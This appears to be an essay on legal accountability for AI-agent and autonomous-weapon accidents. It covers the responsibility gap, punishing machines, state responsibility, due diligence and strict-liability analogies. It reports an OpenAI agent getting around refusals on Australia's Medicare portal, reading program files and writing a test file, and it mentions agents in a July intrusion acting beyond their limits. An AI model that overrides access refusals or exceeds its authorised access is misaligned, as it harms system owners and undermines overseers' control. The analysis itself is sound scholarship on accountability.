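*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes a legal argument for banning fully autonomous weapons. A commander who deliberately used one to kill civilians would be guilty of a war crime. Without that intention, prosecutors would have to rely on command responsibility, which makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A weapon has no state of mind, so it cannot commit a crime for which its commander could be held responsible. The commander might also have no warning of what the weapon was about to do, and could not punish it afterwards.

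The premise about prediction is true of today's agents if it means that nobody can predict exactly what they will do. But the first premise is too strict. A driver who shuts his eyes on a busy road cannot predict whom he will hit, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. He is responsible because he chose to take a kind of risk he understood. People likewise choose to deploy an agent, and decide what it can access and when to stop it.

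This reply does not cover an accident that happens despite proper care, or the first accident of a kind nobody had imagined. That leaves a gap only if someone must be to blame for every serious harm. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued against that view in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Society accepts some risk that a bridge will collapse, and if engineers have met a reasonable standard, a rare failure may be nobody's fault. The standard would have to be strict, and the people exposed to the risk should have some say in it. Sparrow's requirement is more plausible in war than elsewhere, since the victims of a weapon usually haven't agreed to the risk.

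Blame can also be hard to assign when many people each contributed a little. The international criminal lawyer Marta Bo argued in 2025 that errors involving military AI are attributable to the whole organisation rather than to the last person who touched the system. In July, some people at OpenAI designed the test, others removed the filters and others judged the alerts. Perhaps none of them did anything that would justify a criminal charge, but the company could still have been at fault for not making anyone responsible for putting the warnings together.

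Criminal law can already punish organisations for failures of this kind. Under a 2007 British law, an organisation is guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities grossly breaches a duty of care and causes a death. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach, but prosecutors do not have to show that any one of them committed manslaughter. The usual penalty is a fine, which has little effect if the company cannot pay. The law would not have covered the incidents of 2026, because nobody died, but lawmakers could create a similar offence for serious damage by AI agents.

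The obstacle Human Rights Watch identifies arises because a commander's guilt depends on a subordinate's crime. A law could remove it by punishing the commander's own conduct, such as sending out a weapon without testing it or failing to recall it after a malfunction. International criminal law would need amending, because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and recklessness is usually not enough.

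### The wish to punish machines

Some people would blame the AI system itself. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested this with 347 participants in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021). They described an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and told each group something different about how sophisticated it was. Participants were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it had understood the risk. The results also suggest that they blamed the human user less when the system was more sophisticated.

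*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and three co-authors, reports two studies, with 3,559 participants in total, on harm caused by AI systems and robots. Participants wanted to punish the machines but did not think they had the mental states that normally justify punishment. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give them what they deserved, and did not want machines to own assets, which they would need to pay a fine.

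These were reactions to imagined cases, and being asked whether a machine deserves punishment may make people take the idea more seriously. Real victims might want something else. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm and asked for accountability, but no one at his company had been killed or seriously injured.

John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people look for someone to punish when an agent causes serious harm, so as robots cause more of it, people will want to punish the robots or the humans behind them. But robots cannot deserve punishment, and the humans will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it. Danaher calls this unmet demand for punishment the retribution gap. He warns that the public may punish a scapegoat, or lose confidence in the law if nobody is punished. He also sees an opportunity for those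 who think criminal justice relies too much on retribution.

The prediction about scapegoats is the most worrying, and Vasquez's prosecution shows how it could happen, although she was at fault too. A court might satisfy some of the demand by explaining publicly what had gone wrong and making the company repair it, but the experiments did not test this.

Punishing the machine would achieve little. A threat is unlikely to deter it, for the same reasons that make retaliation against an AI system ineffective. Shutting it down would prevent further harm, and retraining it might correct its behaviour, but an engineer can do both without a trial. Its owner would pay any fine. Retribution is meant to make the offender suffer, and there is no accepted evidence that current systems can. Even if they could, it would be hard to say which system deserved to suffer. Most of the agents in the July intrusion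 were copies of one model, and punishing that model would also affect copies that had refused to take part.

Convicting an AI system might still express society's condemnation and acknowledge that victims were wronged. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch took this possibility seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but concluded that modest changes to criminal law and wider civil liability would work better. Condemning the machine could also do harm if it drew blame away from its user, as Kneer and Stuart's results suggest it might, so a company would have good reason to welcome the conviction of its own software.

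## What one state owes another for an accident

The July intrusion involved two American companies, so American law could settle it. Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government server. When an accident crosses a border, the injured government may want redress from the company's home country as well as from the company. Under international law, that country generally owes redress only if it broke a duty of its own.

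### The breach of the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers it, ran a public website where researchers could look up statistics such as spending. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into parts of that site it had no right to use.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and that it first failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Medicare site also refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusals. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence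 that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It could have sent a short warning first, as it did with Hugging Face in July.

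Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September. The transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), shows that a journalist asked whether a foreign state was behind it. By then Australia had OpenAI's admission, but *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that government systems had failed to detect the intrusion. If they had detected it in June, officials would have had only their own logs to determine whether a foreign state was responsible.

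Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. He ordered a rapid review and referred the incident to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee in October and described new measures to control the company's agents.

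The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting rules, coordination within government, the duties of AI companies, the security of government networks, and whether existing offences and penalties are enough to deter such incidents. They do not mention a claim against the United States.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable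 steps to prevent the harm. The government also plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and expects to put its AI standards before parliament in 2027.

These plans are for future accidents. In November the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reported that it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Australia had announced no fine or charge against OpenAI by the start of December.

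### Whose act was it?

The Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts contain the main rules on what states owe each other for wrongdoing. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, completed them in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as statements of existing law.

Under Article 2, a state is responsible when conduct that the law treats as its own (legal attribution) breaches one of its international obligations. The articles contain no general requirement of intent or carelessness. Whether the state must have intended the harm depends on the obligation. Genocide requires intent, but a state can violate another's territory by mistake.

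In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan, where it damaged property but hurt nobody. India blamed a technical malfunction, expressed regret and later dismissed three air force officers. The air force is part of the Indian state, so the launch was easy to attribute to India, and India's lack of intent did not make it lawful to send a missile across the border.

The answer on attribution depends on who runs the agent.

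| Who runs the agent | Does an uninstructed action count as the state's? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces or another government body | Yes, even if the agent exceeds its orders | The British test in July |
| A company exercising public powers that the law gives it | Yes, while it is using those powers | A contractor whose agent decides visa applications |
| A company working on the state's instructions | Usually only if the state controlled the operation itself | A contractor that gathers intelligence |
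| A company acting for itself | No, unless the state adopts the action as its own | The Medicare breach |

The Commission wrote these rules with human officials in mind. An official acting in his official capacity acts for the state even when he disobeys orders. An AI agent is not an official, so the simplest approach is to treat it as equipment and hold the state that deployed it responsible for the results. Otherwise an army could escape responsibility by replacing soldiers with machines.

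OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government ordered, controlled or endorsed the agent's research. Licensing a company or buying its products would not make the company's acts the government's own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled on abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. It held that even this support did not make the abuses American acts, because the United States did not have effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The Medicare breach therefore falls well short of the attribution test.

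The British test is a stronger case for state responsibility, although it attracted less diplomatic attention. AISI is a government body, so its agents' actions were attributable to Britain under international law, even though nobody there had sanctioned them. But Britain would be responsible only if an action broke a duty it owed to another state, and a code contribution that a volunteer rejected probably did not.

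If the US armed forces had run the Medicare agent, its conduct would have counted as that of the United States, but Australia would still have had to show a breach. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs applies only to coercion, and the agent was just looking for statistics. Australia could instead claim a violation of its sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether a computer intrusion can violate sovereignty without coercion. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that current international law contained no rule to that effect, while France says that such an intrusion can be a violation. International law also has no general ban on spying, so reading the files would be weak grounds for a claim. Writing the test file to the server would be slightly stronger grounds, but the file did no known damage.

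The armed forces might plead *force majeure*, a defence for a state that could not perform its duty because of an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control. The defence fails if the state caused the situation by its own conduct or had accepted the risk. After the incidents of 2026, a state that ran an agent without proper limits would struggle to argue that the agent's escape was unforeseen.

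If Australia overcame these obstacles, the United States would have to make full reparation and stop the conduct if it was continuing. For the Medicare breach, reparation might mean a formal apology and payment for investigating and repairing the server. An arbitrator could reduce the compensation if Australia's negligence had contributed to the damage, and the portal was an old system that the government has since decided to replace.

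### When countermeasures are lawful

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a trade treaty, that an injured state may take against a state that has wronged it. The 2001 articles allow countermeasures only to make the responsible state stop the breach and repair the harm, not to punish it.

The injured state must first ask the other state to meet its obligations, then give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, should be reversible where possible, and may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must also end once the other state complies. A state that complies can therefore expect the pressure to stop, an assurance that Schelling considered half of any threat.

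An injured state also takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it blames the wrong country, its countermeasure is an unlawful act against an innocent state, which may then respond with countermeasures of its own. Sincerely believing the accusation is no defence. Mistaking an accident for an attack can therefore have legal as well as military consequences.

An accident caused by a private company often gives no ground for countermeasures because the company's home state has done nothing wrong. If Australia had suspended a treaty with the United States over the Medicare breach, Australia would itself have broken international law. The breach was also over long before Australia heard of it, so a countermeasure could only have sought reparation, which the United States did not owe.

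Australia can still prosecute or fine OpenAI if the company broke Australian law. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cancelling an official visit or, if no trade agreement forbids it, refusing to buy the company's products. These steps, which lawyers call retorsion, require no proof of wrongdoing, so they suit cases in which the facts are unclear.

The case is harder when an agent is still doing damage. Suppose an agent on a server in another country is shutting down hospitals, and nobody in that country can be reached. The injured state may want to enter the server and stop the agent, but doing so could violate the other country's sovereignty. The injured state cannot justify the intrusion as a countermeasure unless the other country has committed a wrongful act.

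The intruding state might plead necessity, a defence that does not depend on anyone's wrongdoing. The intrusion would have to be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The state relying on the defence must also not have contributed to the danger. Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1997 the ICJ rejected Hungary's claim that environmental danger justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, partly because the danger was not imminent and Hungary had other ways to respond. A hospital emergency might meet the test, but the Medicare breach would clearly have failed it.

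### Due diligence

A state can also break its duty of due diligence by failing to control a private company. This duty requires the state to take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its control from seriously harming other states. The state is responsible for its own failure, but the company's act is still considered private.

The Trail Smelter arbitration addressed a state's responsibility for damage that a private company caused in another country. A privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid $350,000 for damage up to 1932. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 for later damage. In 1941 it held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, provided that clear and convincing evidence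 establishes the injury. It also ordered the smelter to limit its emissions and keep measuring them.

The smelter's location was known, and it polluted for years. Canada had also agreed to the arbitration, so the case does not show that a state must submit to such a claim. But the remedy would work well for AI companies, because the tribunal combined compensation with limits and monitoring.

Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ ruled in 1949 that Albania was responsible anyway, because the mines could not have been laid without its knowledge and it had not warned the ships. The court held that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

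In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But it allowed Britain to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the area and Britain could not investigate there. A victim of an AI accident is in a similar position if the system's logs are abroad.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say it does. They argue that the principle is general and that servers are on some state's territory, just as smelters are. The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted or denied that a binding rule exists, mainly because too few states have behaved as if they were legally obliged to follow one. They can point to a 2015 report by a UN group of government experts, which listed a version of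 the duty among voluntary norms that states "should" follow.

Some governments also fear having to monitor all the traffic on their networks. This objection is weaker, because due diligence requires only steps that are reasonable given what a state is able to do. But it has influenced even those who accept the duty. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an unofficial guide to international law in cyberspace, treats due diligence as binding but rejects a general duty to prevent harmful operations in advance. According to the manual, a state has to act against an operation that is under way or about to begin if it knows or should know about it.

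A duty of that kind would rarely help with an AI accident. The Medicare agent had finished weeks before even OpenAI noticed, so American officials could not have stopped it. Environmental law is more demanding. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ held that states must assess the risk of an industrial project beforehand if it may cause significant harm across a border. An equivalent rule for AI would require governments to check, before large tests, how developers contain their agents. The Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, cover only harm caused by physical consequences, so they would not apply to copied files.

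Even under the stricter standard, Australia would have a weak claim over the June accident, since the harm was slight and few people outside the laboratories knew that agents could do this. Its claim over a similar accident in 2027 would be stronger, because the United States could no longer claim surprise. US agencies have also published ten practices for preventing such incidents, and Australia could ask why the United States had left them voluntary. If the United States knew that an agent was still inside a foreign network and did nothing, the injured state could also have grounds for countermeasures, provided that due diligence is binding. Countries that host many AI developers therefore have an interest in keeping due diligence voluntary.

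### Mistakes in the use of force

A military AI system can cause a fatal accident, and the victim state may claim the right to respond with force. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. An AI system could cause an unjustified use of force by firing a weapon uninstructed or by leading a human commander to believe wrongly that an attack was coming.

If an autonomous drone belonging to a state's armed forces crosses a border and bombs a barracks because of a fault, the attack is attributable to that state, which owes reparation. It is less certain whether the other state may retaliate in self-defence. Olivier Corten argues in *The Law Against War* that the ban on force covers acts meant to impose one state's will on another, so a genuine mistake would fall outside it. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ also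 asked whether earlier incidents had been aimed at the United States.

A state under fire may shoot down a drone in its own airspace whatever the cause, so it can protect itself even if it cannot know whether the attack was intended. Intent becomes important when the state considers striking the drone's base. If the attack has stopped and the other side has explained the fault and grounded its remaining drones, a strike would be hard to justify as defence.

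The case of a misled commander resembles a 1988 disaster in which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's computer system recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

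It is unclear whether a commander's honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state. In the oil platforms case, the ICJ called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective", which leaves little room for mistaken beliefs. Human rights courts have been more forgiving to the person who fires but stricter about the preparations. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, honestly believing that they were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights did not fault the soldiers for shooting, but it found Britain in breach by ten votes to nine, partly because the authorities had presented guesses to the soldiers as certainties.

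That reasoning suggests a standard of care for military AI. A state should test the system under realistic conditions, make it show how uncertain its warnings are, check them against an independent source if there is time, and keep the ability to recall a weapon. A state that did none of this could not call its mistake reasonable, even if the commander had no reason to doubt the warning.

If reasonable care excused a state completely, as it excuses a defendant in negligence law, the families of people killed despite that care would receive nothing. A better rule would let care reduce the state's blame and weaken the case for a forceful response, but still require the state to pay compensation. Governments often do roughly this already, but they present the payment as a gift.

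### The Space Liability Convention and Cosmos 954

States have accepted liability without fault in at least one field. Under the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, where both sides have accepted some danger, liability requires fault.

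A state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can qualify for the same object, and each is then liable for the whole loss. Private launches count too. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for private space activities, which they must authorise and supervise. This removes the obstacle that private ownership created in the Medicare case and gives governments a reason to license launch companies and make them buy insurance.

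The best-known claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, which scattered radioactive debris across a large area of northern Canada on 24 January 1978. The search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only about 6 million, mainly for costs it would not have had without the crash. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million, without accepting liability.

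Canada received money from a rival superpower during the Cold War without having to show why the satellite had failed. But it recovered only about a fifth of its costs, and that took three years. The Convention provides for a claims commission to hear disputes, but the commission's decision is binding only if both states agree, so Canada had reason to settle.

For AI, the equivalent of a launching state could be the developer's home country, the operator's home country, or the country where the agent runs. Holding each of them liable for the whole loss would spare the victim from working out their shares. The treaty would also need a wider definition of damage than the Space Convention's, which covers death, injury, harm to health and damage to property. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged its land by making it unfit for use. Australia could try the same argument about a server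 it could not trust until the server had been checked, but a treaty written for AI should include the cost of investigation and repair.

Tracing an accident to whoever was responsible would be the greatest practical difficulty. Governments register satellites, and radar can track them, but nobody keeps a public register of AI agents. Under the Space Convention, the one-year limit for claims can run from when a state identifies who was responsible, which helps a little if the discovery comes late. An AI treaty would need that rule as well as signed credentials and protected logs.

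### War torts

*War Torts* (2016), by the American law professor Rebecca Crootof, argues that the law needs torts alongside crimes. An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone intending it or being reckless. This would look like a war crime, but no one could be convicted of it. Under Crootof's proposal, the state that used the weapon would be responsible for serious violations of the law of war, whatever its soldiers had intended.

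Treaties have imposed part of this duty since 1907, requiring a state to pay compensation for violations by its armed forces. But the claim usually belongs to the other state, which may trade it away in a peace settlement, and individual victims rarely have a court that will hear them. Crootof's proposal would therefore achieve little without a body that could receive claims and obtain the weapon's records.

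It also leaves out people harmed by lawful attacks. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. A Pentagon review found mistakes but no violation of the law. The department disciplined nobody and offered the family a discretionary payment. Crootof's second article, also called *War Torts* (2022), extends her proposal to such cases. States would have to pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful, and whatever weapon they used.

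The wider version, which covers ordinary weapons as well as autonomous ones, avoids a bad incentive. If states had to pay only for the mistakes of autonomous weapons, a commander might choose a less accurate ordinary weapon to avoid the bill. But the wider version would be far more expensive, since most wars harm many civilians. A rich state might come to regard the payments as the price of killing, so they would have to supplement criminal trials, not replace them.

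### Why states resist these duties

Governments prefer voluntary payments because they can choose the amount and avoid setting a precedent. The United States paid for Flight 655 and the Soviet Union paid for Cosmos 954, both without admitting liability. A binding duty to pay would also require evidence, and armed forces do not want to give a weapon's records to an enemy's lawyers.

The costs would fall unevenly too. Suppose 100 cross-border AI accidents a year each do $1 million of harm. Under a strict liability treaty, a country where 70 start and 10 strike would pay a net $60 million a year. A country where 2 start and 20 strike would receive a net $18 million. The United States is probably like the first country and Australia like the second. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar imbalance over satellites, but serious damage on the ground was rare and the two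 countries had spent nearly a decade negotiating the terms.

Australia has looked for support among countries in a similar position. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that on 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call, started by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of the most advanced AI models. The call creates no right to compensation. Australia's planned standards could achieve more without American consent, because they would apply to every leading AI company that wants to operate in the country. They would not bind a company that does no business there, or another state's armed forces.
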